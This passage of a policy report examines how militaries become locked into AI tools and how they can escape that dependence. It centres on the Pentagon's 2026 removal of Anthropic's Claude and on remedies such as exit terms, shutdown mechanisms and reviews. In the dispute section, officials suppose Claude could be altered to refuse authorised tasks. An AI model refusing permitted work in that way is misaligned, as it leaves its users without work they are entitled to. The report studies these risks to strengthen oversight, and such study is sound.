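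A clear standard of failure, such as the one for codes, does not guarantee correction either. In the Second World War, Japanese carelessness with codes helped the Americans discover the plan to attack Midway. The following year the Americans decrypted the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, who had commanded the Japanese fleet, and shot down his aircraft. They had good reason to hide that they could read Japanese messages. An enemy who has learned to fool the launcher tool would likewise try to keep the army from noticing.

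### Rivalry, outside costs and tools in use

Competition between states mostly weakens the motive to change course. Sullivan quotes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as the greater risk. Under the strategy, officials review the funding of exercises that do not use AI enough. A commander who withdraws a doubtful tool could therefore lose funding.

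Rivalry can also make change easier. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan sees this spending as a sign that the military can absorb losses no business would accept. But it also gave the Pentagon relationships with several possible replacement suppliers before it needed one.

The motive to correct a tool is also weaker when its mistakes hurt other people. Taxpayers fund failed projects, and civilians suffer from bad strikes. Sullivan adds that harm can grow without any error. He reports that AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The legal test for expected civilian harm applies to each strike separately, so total deaths can rise steeply even if every strike is lawful. A headquarters that measures its performance by the number of targets would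 record the faster targeting as progress.

Sullivan also applies this argument to Ukraine, where foreign companies test weapons at the front and Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed when those weapons fail. The companies may be insulated from these failures, but the Ukrainian army loses its own people when a tool fails, so it has a strong motive to demand a better one.

Removing a tool during operations is riskier because a temporary loss of performance can lead to deaths. This risk does not hide errors, and it falls when the fighting eases. It also gives people who like the tool a respectable reason to delay its removal, so outsiders have trouble telling caution from reluctance to give it up.

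### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude models from its systems just as a war with Iran was beginning. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to the Reuters report *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026). In March 2026 no other company's models were running on those networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

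The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of the dispute. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

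Part of Anthropic's argument is technical. It says Claude is not ready for safe use in either role, according to the court's summary in the *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told CBS News that crossing these lines would go against American values. He denied that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations and said the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

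The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, and that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, also said Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave troops with ineffective weapons and protection, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

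The two sides disagree about what Anthropic prohibited. In November, Michael said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exceptions in Anthropic's account, though Michael may have been describing the terms before Anthropic made its concessions.

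The Pentagon ordered the removal for reasons other than bad advice from Claude, so the case is weak evidence about whether an army would notice that a model was giving bad advice. It can still show how hard it is to remove a model once senior leaders want it gone.

### The designation and the courts

On 27 February, after talks had failed, President Trump and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Within a week, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work. No American company had been designated one before.

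In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reports that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using the products in their defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no viable alternative.

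Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which ended differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the administrative record behind those measures as "slim". Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had wanted to make a public example of the company.

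The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode. The majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also described alarm at the Pentagon after an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

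The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes this ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). According to the firm, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a security risk too.

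The ruling is based on a real dependence, since the company that trains a commercial model can also change it later. Replacing Anthropic with another company does not remove that dependence, though the new company may accept terms the Pentagon prefers.

The war made removing Claude more dangerous for the people using it, but it also made judges less willing to delay the removal. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict.

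Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

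### Removing Claude during a war

US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening attacks on Iran less than 24 hours after the 27 February announcement. In the March Reuters report, one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data.

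The work involved more than switching models. Two people familiar with the Maven Smart System told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single language-model supplier for any part of its work.

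A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

Waiting can be rational for each team without being good for the whole department. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to rebuild its workflows, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will lift the ban first. Waiting saves the team 40 hours on average. But if 50 teams wait and the ban stays, the department reaches the deadline with 5,000 hours of work left. These teams delay because they think they may not need to switch, rather than because they lack the resources to do so.

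By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The 180 days in Davies's memo had ended on 2 September, so on Michael's schedule the department would finish only about four weeks late.

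In October, about seven months after the memo, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department may have finished so much faster than Saunders estimated because officials sped up certification, companies had already begun the work, or some users did without. These explanations imply very different things about how difficult the change was, and the public statements do not show which is right.

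On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the tasks Anthropic had refused to do. This answer, his most recent, is narrower than the spokesperson's statement and leaves open whether the Pentagon still uses Claude for other purposes.

### How well the replacements worked

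OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over at least part of Claude's work. According to Michael, Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But in March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be accurate, since the models changed in the six months between them. However, Michael was defending a policy he had argued for, and the contractor spoke before the migration had properly begun.

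Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday office work, which could not run the official's own agents or connect to an email inbox. The complaint is about the software around the models, so it is not evidence that Claude would have done better on the same platform.

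In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They cited reports that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but those reports date from March. Their doubt about the replacement's quality is better founded, because Michael's remarks were about user satisfaction and speed, not errors.

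Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon already had contracts with four AI companies in 2025, but only Anthropic's models were available on classified networks when the dispute began. A contract with a second supplier helps little in an emergency if the supplier's model is not approved to run where the army needs it.

The removal left Maven in place. Toh and Mullins consider dependence on privately run data systems such as Maven more serious than dependence on any one AI company. The evidence from 2026 at least partly supports this view, since the Pentagon changed language models in months but did not try to change the platform.

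### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In the Pentagon's earlier split with an AI company, the supplier chose to leave. After thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, Google told staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran into 2019. The Pentagon therefore had months of notice and did not have to remove a working tool in the middle of a major campaign.

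Project Maven continued after Google left. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract and that Microsoft and Amazon also took on work. They call Google the Pentagon's primary industry partner at the time, but the project had many suppliers and its managers were used to replacing them, which probably made losing Google manageable.

The protest led to a change of contractor, but the Pentagon continued the work. It may also have allowed a deeper dependence to develop, because Palantir went on to become Maven's main supplier. Google later dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in 2026 its models were among those the Pentagon tested as replacements for Claude.

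### The Army's intelligence system

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army, or DCGS-A, was the US Army's main system for collecting, analysing and sharing intelligence. Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that it was slow, unreliable and hard to use. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior US intelligence officer there, submitted an urgent request for a better analysis tool, and some units asked for Palantir's software by name. The Army continued to develop DCGS-A.

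Its leaders reasonably worried that Palantir's proprietary software would not share data well with other systems, whereas DCGS-A connected to many sources of intelligence. Palantir's supporters replied that these connections were of little use if soldiers could not work with the result. The dispute was partly about whether the needs of an analyst in the field mattered more than those of the wider intelligence network.

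When the Army sought a contractor to develop the next version, Palantir broke the deadlock by suing. In October 2016 the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly examined whether a commercial product could meet its needs, as the law requires. The court did not order the Army to buy Palantir's software. The Army then held a competition between Palantir and Raytheon, had soldiers test both products, and chose Palantir in March 2019.

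Nearly nine years had passed since Flynn's request. The new software went only to tactical units, and the Army left other parts of DCGS-A for later stages. This case comes closer to lock-in than the removal of Claude, because an alternative existed, users asked for it, and the Army spent years defending its existing programme. But it is unclear how much of the delay came from the cost of switching, because managers with a programme to protect might have resisted even a cheap replacement.

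### Floppy disks in nuclear command

The US Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to the country's nuclear forces, shows how long old technology can last when a failure could be catastrophic, though it isn't an AI system and doesn't recommend targets. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the system still ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Spare parts were obsolete and hard to find.

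The Pentagon planned to modernise the storage by the end of the 2017 fiscal year, but the Air Force did not finish until June 2019, when it moved to secure solid-state storage, according to a C4ISRNET report that October. The old computers stayed in service. Officers saw their age as an advantage, because the computers were not connected to the internet and attackers could not use it to break into them.

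It is hard to call the disks a mistake. They were slow and old, but the system did its job, and any replacement could have introduced new faults into nuclear command. The case for keeping them weakened as parts ran out and fewer people knew how to repair the equipment. The Air Force responded by replacing the storage first, which improved one part of the system without having to redesign everything at once.

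### What changed, and whether delay meant lock-in

| Case | What was replaced | Time taken | What forced the change | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | The language model and its supplier | About seven months, on the Pentagon's account | An order from the defence secretary | Maven, its data and Palantir's role |
| Google | One supplier of image recognition | Months, with notice | Protest by Google's employees | Project Maven and its purpose |
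| DCGS-A | Software for tactical units | Nearly nine years from the first urgent request | A lawsuit, after years of complaints | Other parts of the system |
| Nuclear command | Floppy disks | About three years from the 2016 report | Ageing equipment and scarce parts | The 1970s computers |

Models, component suppliers and storage devices proved replaceable. The Army also replaced a major piece of analysis software, but only in part and after a long fight. In none of these cases did an armed force replace a whole platform together with its data model and working habits. Such a change may be possible, but the removal of Claude is not evidence for it.

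A delay looks like a prudent transition when an organisation uses the time to prepare a replacement and the remaining work shrinks. The Pentagon's migration away from Claude broadly fits. The department tested other models, moved Maven first and finished the rest soon after its deadline. Some staff stalled, and rebuilding their workflows took real effort, but this did not keep the department on Claude. The seven-month delay, which came during a war, is therefore poor evidence of lock-in.

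The years before Palantir's lawsuit are harder to justify as a transition, because the Army spent them extending DCGS-A rather than preparing to leave it. Whether this was lock-in depends on the Army's estimates of switching costs in 2010 and 2016. If those estimates were low, or if the Army made none, institutional self-interest would be a better explanation.

The speed of each change also depended on who wanted it. The defence secretary objected to a supplier's terms and had its model removed within months, while soldiers who complained that their software worked poorly waited almost nine years for part of it to change. Four cases cannot establish a general rule, and the two systems were very different in size. But an analyst who discovers that a targeting tool is making mistakes is in much the same position as those soldiers.

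## Measures to prevent or undo lock-in

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the remedies for lock-in. Careful development and well-written contracts can address problems early, when change is easy, but only if somebody foresaw them. Reviews, error records and exercises can reveal the problems that nobody foresaw, but by then change is harder.

### Ten pillars for developers and integrators

The ten pillars of responsible development come from *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency* (2024). Müller and colleagues adapted them for integrators in 2026. Both versions draw on a general guide to ethics in mathematical work and cover the stages of a project from the decision to begin it to plans for an emergency.

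A developer can choose the training data, but an integrator who receives a finished language model can only try to find out what that data contained. In the table, the integrator's questions follow Müller and colleagues, and the developer's questions are hypothetical ones for the launcher tool.

| Pillar | Developer of the launcher tool | Integrator of an off-the-shelf language model |
|---|---|---|
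| 1. Initialisation | Does the army need this tool? | Can anyone use this model responsibly in decisions on war? |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Have analysts helped to design it? | Which languages and cultures might the model misread? |
| 3. Handling data and development | Which images may the team use? | Is the training data poisoned, irrelevant or forbidden? |
| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | What is lost if the team discards blurred images? | How much can fine-tuning change? |
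| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution | Is "long vehicle" a fair proxy for "launcher"? | How much reliability is worth giving up for ease of use? |
| 6. Communication and documentation | Does the manual define "launcher"? | What must users know about the model's limits? |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | How would anyone learn of missed launchers? | How would anyone know that the advice was wrong? |
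| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Can analysts see why the tool flagged a tile? | Which factors did the model leave out? |
| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | Whose losses count when the team sets the threshold? | Does the model favour its maker's country or company? |
| 10. Emergency response strategies | How do users turn the tool off? | What happens if the advice leads towards war? |

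The pillars mainly address early choices that later users inherit, such as proxies, labels and base models. Applying them takes staff time, and an honest answer to the first question could end the project. Müller and colleagues say that industry, researchers and teachers have already tried and tested the pillars, but report no results from a military system.

A team could also answer all ten questions without changing anything, since powerful users can overrule an integrator. Müller and colleagues compare this to Congress buying Abrams tanks when the US Army would have preferred other equipment. They recommend mandatory training for integrators, minimum standards for their work, and employment terms that reflect its importance. These measures would do more to change incentives than the questions alone, especially if integrators could refuse to approve a system without losing their jobs.

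Strict safeguards carry a risk of their own. A minister who finds the approved version too restrictive may quietly use the free public one.

### Checking the advice and stopping the system

Müller and colleagues apply the pillars to a hypothetical government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model to advise on using force. The seventh pillar is falsifiability and feedback loops. Nobody can compare a decision on war with its alternative, but the integrator can set up the model to support its advice with facts that people can check.

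Suppose the model recommends calling up the reserves because a neighbour is preparing to attack. It lists three grounds: a tank brigade has left its barracks, field hospitals have opened near the border, and the neighbour has cancelled military leave. An analyst discovers that the brigade and hospitals are taking part in an exercise announced months ago, and that the report of cancelled leave comes from a single website. An attack is still possible, but the leaders now know that the evidence for one is weak.

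This method tests the evidence, which is safer than trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. Müller and colleagues note that language models sometimes give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. The method will not reveal important facts that the model left out.

The same pillar covers two feedback loops. In the first, later base models may learn from decisions that earlier models helped to make, and their performance may decay as a result. An integrator can record when a model contributed to a decision but cannot control what the model's maker uses for training. In the second, rival states' models may react to each other faster than people can follow. Müller and colleagues suggest finding out whether opponents use such models, perhaps through espionage, and limiting how quickly one's own side acts on the models' advice.

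A delay before each military move gives diplomats time to intervene. Suppose two states answer each other's moves with moves that are 20 per cent larger. After ten moves, the response is about six times its original size. At one move an hour, this takes ten hours, but if one state waits a day before each of its five moves, it takes about five days. The delay does not make the moves any smaller, and it would also slow the response to a real attack.

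The tenth pillar, emergency response, covers cases where a model fails, is hacked by an enemy or recommends an unnecessary war. Müller and colleagues propose that the model should never act on its own and that the government should have a central way to shut down all use of it. Several people should independently verify the grounds for any attack based on its advice. Weapons used in the first attack should have an abort mechanism, and the government should prepare diplomatic channels and a policy on restitution.

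Human checks work much better when they are independent. If three officials each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a false warning and examine separate evidence, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all read the same summary, the chance that all three miss it could stay close to one in two. The last measures in the plan are the weakest, since an enemy might imitate an abort signal and restitution cannot undo deaths. A central shutdown is more useful if staff can still do the work without the model.

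### Open interfaces, data rights and exit terms

System design and contracts can make it easier to leave a supplier. A modular open system consists of parts that connect through published interfaces, so an army can replace one part without rebuilding the others. In the earlier example of an army with 100 data sources and ten tools, changing platforms meant rebuilding 110 interfaces, which took 220 weeks of engineering work. If 80 of those interfaces used a published format that the new platform could already read, the army would need to rebuild only 30, which would take 60 weeks of work. However, it would have to agree on the format and maintain it, and might have to give up features that do not fit.

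Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, recommend two technical standards. Software containers package a program with everything it needs to run, so it can move between cloud providers. ONNX is an open file format for trained models that lets engineers run a model on another company's software. Bright and colleagues say converting a model to ONNX causes no loss of performance, but an army should repeat its tests after converting a targeting model, because even a small change in scores can push a vehicle's score over the alert threshold.

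Data rights determine what an army can take to a new supplier. Bright and colleagues propose contract wording that lets the government keep unlimited rights to the training data it provides and to any datasets made from it. The supplier would also have to hand over the source code, internal parameters and training settings of models trained on government data. Companies may charge more for these terms or refuse them. The wording would let a supplier keep ownership of technology it developed before the contract, so an army that fine-tunes a commercial language model might own its training examples but not the base model.

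Exit clauses set out how the supplier must help if the army leaves, including what format it must return data in and how it must support the changeover. In a brief for Erskine's report, the law professor Ashley Deeks adds that contracts should give the defence department a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations. Without this information, an army could get all its data back and still not understand what it needed to rebuild.

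Exit terms are usually cheaper to negotiate before signing a contract. Bright and colleagues report that the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than Google's would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more. If that estimate was right, staying with Microsoft was sensible at that point, but better exit terms agreed years earlier might have reduced the cost of switching.

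The evidence that modular systems work in armed forces is limited. Bright and colleagues cite the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which a data layer that did not depend on any one supplier drew on more than 50 sources and was available over 99.5 per cent of the time. They do not give the underlying measurements or compare the layer with a single-supplier system, and two of them work for GBL Systems, a contractor. The result suggests that such a layer can run, but not that an army could use it to change suppliers cheaply.

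All these measures reduce switching costs, but they do not restore lost skills or correct bad labels. A strong data-rights clause lets an army move its data to a new supplier, including any incorrect labels.

### Replaceable models under state control

A model's maker can restrict what it does, change it or withdraw it, even if the army owns its data. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, respond to this problem with a design in which commercial models are replaceable parts of a system that the state controls. By "decision sovereignty" they mean state control over six things:

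- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when to change a model or return to an older version
- what the system refuses to do
- the records needed for an audit
- final approval of any action

Keeping a human in the loop is not enough to meet this definition, because a commander may make the final choice from options that the supplier's rules have already narrowed.

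In the proposed design, the models produce analysis in a standard format. Software owned by the state selects the model, checks the results against the state's rules and sends them to people for review. It also records the model version, the instructions and any human changes, so that staff can trace a problem and go back to an earlier version. The state can "pin" a version, which keeps it in use until the state decides to change.

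The design must include a reduced way of working for when no approved model is available. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to summarise 500 intelligence reports a day. If the supplier withdraws the model, the software could send the reports to a second approved model. If that model is also unavailable, staff could read the 50 most urgent reports themselves. The headquarters would lose some capability, but it would know in advance which work to drop.

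Wei and Shu propose asking before purchase whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They also think allies could use different models as long as they shared interfaces for data, rules and audit records. This would address one reason NATO members find it easier to buy the same platform.

The design is untested and depends partly on a proprietary method that Wei and Shu do not disclose. The removal of Claude in 2026 gives the design some indirect support. Workflows built around one company's tools were harder to move, while a contractor that used several suppliers expected little disruption.

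State control also has drawbacks. *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (Plummer, 2025) argues that building models inside the US military would sacrifice speed, because the Pentagon lacks the talent, infrastructure and money to keep up with the leading companies. Wei and Shu's proposal would avoid most of this delay because the state would keep buying commercial models. But the state would still need engineers to maintain the software around them, and if it hired one company to do this, it could become dependent on that company. Palantir already fills much of this role in Maven.

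### American purchasing rules in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that favours replaceable parts (Department of War, 2026). According to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, the strategy promotes modular open systems with accessible data so that other companies can connect their products more easily. AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists continuous testing and rapid model updates as elements of the strategy, which aims to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the strategy to directly affect intellectual-property and data-sharing terms in defence contracts (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026).

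In November 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that contractors must keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme, as Bright and colleagues describe. The Pentagon's classified networks still ran only one company's language models in March 2026, but this does not show that the policy failed, because it was only four months old.

Most US defence programmes buy software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules designed for frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives programme offices enough guidance to buy AI. They imagined a system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and followed it through the planning phase, along with an ordinary flight-planning program for comparison. They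 rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

| Concern | Guidance for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for data origins, label quality or versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
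| Maintenance and updates | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review of whether operators can override the system |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight-planning program, which follows fixed rules and uses established data. Lugo and Davis conclude that the gaps come from what is different about AI. For example, an office could secure the rights to its training images but not record how people labelled them, which might make retraining impossible. It could also treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the extra checks.

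One proposal is to create a separate route for AI within the pathway. Programmes would have to describe their training data in an annex and set triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an older version and renewing approval. These requirements would address the problem of unrecorded early choices, but they would add paperwork in a department that wants to move faster.

The study assesses written guidance, not practice in real programmes. One person did all the rating, and the documents date from November 2025 or earlier, before the January strategy. An experienced office might fill the gaps in the guidance itself. The proposed annex also might not help a careless office, which could complete it and then ignore it.

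### Legal and safety reviews after deployment

A review before purchase cannot cover later versions of a model or unplanned uses. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend in Erskine's report that experts identify in advance which events should trigger a new risk assessment. For the launcher tool, these might include a new model version, a move to another theatre and a new connection to planning software. An annual review would catch slower changes.

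The army could also order a review whenever accuracy falls below a set level. But if it measures accuracy by how often analysts confirm alerts, measured accuracy will rise as they check the alerts less. A trigger such as a new version number is harder to miss.

Existing rules differ in whether they require such reviews:

| Rule | Status | Review after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Binding on its parties, including the UK but not the US | No fixed date or trigger |
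| US software pathway and related guidance | Part binding, part advisory | Continuous testing, but no set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binding within the Pentagon | New testing after changes to a weapon |
| UK directive JSP 936 on dependable AI | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Assurance throughout a system's life |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Not legally binding | Testing throughout a system's life, with monitoring of systems that keep learning |

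Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Müller and colleagues suggest that systems advising on the resort to force should follow the same rules, but software that only gives advice is not clearly a weapon, means or method of warfare. A state might also decide that a retrained model is not "new". The American directive on autonomy is clearer about changes to existing systems, but it covers weapons, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets.

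Lugo and Davis describe a 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget on buying AI across the federal government. It supports continued monitoring, independent evaluation and performance standards for new versions. However, the memorandum exempts national security systems, so a programme office could probably choose whether to apply these terms to a targeting tool.

The British directive is the broadest of these national rules, but critics doubt how much it restrains. Müller and colleagues cite one who called it "a doctrine of process, not prohibition", though they consider the directive a promising early step. They also object that international frameworks such as the Political Declaration describe good outcomes without explaining how developers, integrators or users should achieve them.

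Repeated reviews address errors that persist because nobody re-examines a system. They take scarce experts' time and may interrupt operations. No published evidence shows that any of these rules has prevented or reversed lock-in. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, drawing on the control of other dangerous technologies such as nuclear power. Its inspectors would have less reason than a programme office to approve a doubtful system, but they would need access to classified data and the authority to stop the system's use.

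### Limits on use and records of errors

An army can also restrict where a system operates and what decisions it informs. In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting the uses of AI-assisted warning data in nuclear command and prioritizing tasks such as planning how to evade an attack or verifying arms-control agreements. Uncertain warnings would then have less direct influence on decisions to strike.

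The launcher tool might be approved only for the region where the army tested it. In the earlier comparison of two theatres, this limit would have forced a local test before commanders in the new theatre relied on alerts that were mostly false. The drawback is that troops in the new theatre might have no tool when they urgently need one. Soldiers using Maven have already turned off algorithms when accuracy fell, so such limits can work when users can see the problem.

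Many errors are hard to see, so an army needs records that do not depend on the tool or the people responsible for it. Deeks recommends careful and transparent reviews after AI errors in the field, possibly modelled on investigations of civilian casualties. If investigators outside the chain of command keep the records, officers have less opportunity to count a doubtful strike as a success. The records would also provide better labels for retraining the tool.

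Investigations after strikes still cannot reveal launchers that the tool missed. Only two of the roughly 9,880 tiles that the tool leaves unflagged each day contain a launcher, so inspectors who checked 100 of them at random each day would find a launcher about every 50 days. Checking tiles that scored just below the threshold might be quicker, but could miss well-camouflaged launchers with very low scores.

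### Exercises without the tool

If analysts occasionally search all the imagery by eye, without seeing the tool's flags, they can find launchers it missed while practising their own skills. In the earlier example, 40 analysts found 17 of the day's 20 launchers this way. If the launchers the tool misses are no harder for people to see than the others, one day's search should reveal one or two of them. That is far more than the random check would find, though the search takes the whole team.

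The exercise addresses deskilling and tests whether the army could stop using the tool. One day a month would use about 5 per cent of the analysts' working time. In another brief in Erskine's report, Neil Renic argues that such "slack" is worth having because a system built for maximum efficiency is brittle when conditions change. He also suggests virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed of decisions, to find the speed at which people can no longer maintain meaningful control.

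Analysts who find 85 per cent of launchers on average would still find 15 or fewer out of 20 on about one day in six, so a supervisor should look at several exercises before concluding that skill has declined. The exercises should also include people who joined after the tool arrived, since they may never have learned to work without it.

Exercises can also test a change of provider. Bright and colleagues recommend moving work between providers every quarter to check that the work can still run. This would uncover missing files and expired permissions, but analysts might not notice a difference if the new provider runs the same model. An army therefore needs this kind of exercise to test the software, as well as the other kind to test its people.

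There is little direct evidence on how often analysts need to practise. The US Naval Academy offers a partial comparison. It stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A military school can therefore restore a skill after more than a decade, at least while some people still know how to teach it.

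The January strategy may discourage exercises without AI, because it calls for reviewing the funding of exercises that use too little of it. To avoid this, the department would need to count practice without AI as part of using AI responsibly.

### The cost of frequent replacement

Replacing models often may reduce dependence on any one of them, but each new model can make different mistakes. Suppose an army's old tool for finding launchers misses 10 in 100, and its replacement misses 8, including 5 that the old tool would have found. The new tool is better overall, but the analysts have learned to search by hand for the kinds of launcher the old tool missed, and they do not yet know which kinds the new one misses. Until they learn this, the army could find fewer launchers than before.

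Frequent replacement can also leave too little time for testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers need 2,995 cases without such an error. If experts can assess 100 cases a day, the test takes 30 days, which is the whole period the January strategy allows for putting a new model into service. That would leave no time to fix any problems found. If a supplier released a new model every month, each one would be out of date by the time it passed.

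An army can keep using the old version while it tests the new one, but only if its contract lets it pin that version and it has enough computing power and staff to run both. If the old version has security faults that make waiting dangerous, the army might install an urgent fix after a shorter test and restrict the system's use until the full test is complete.

An army could rehearse replacing its model every quarter but make the change only when a test shows a worthwhile improvement or the current model has a serious fault. Analysts would then have time to learn a model's weaknesses, and the army could still leave its supplier quickly in an emergency.
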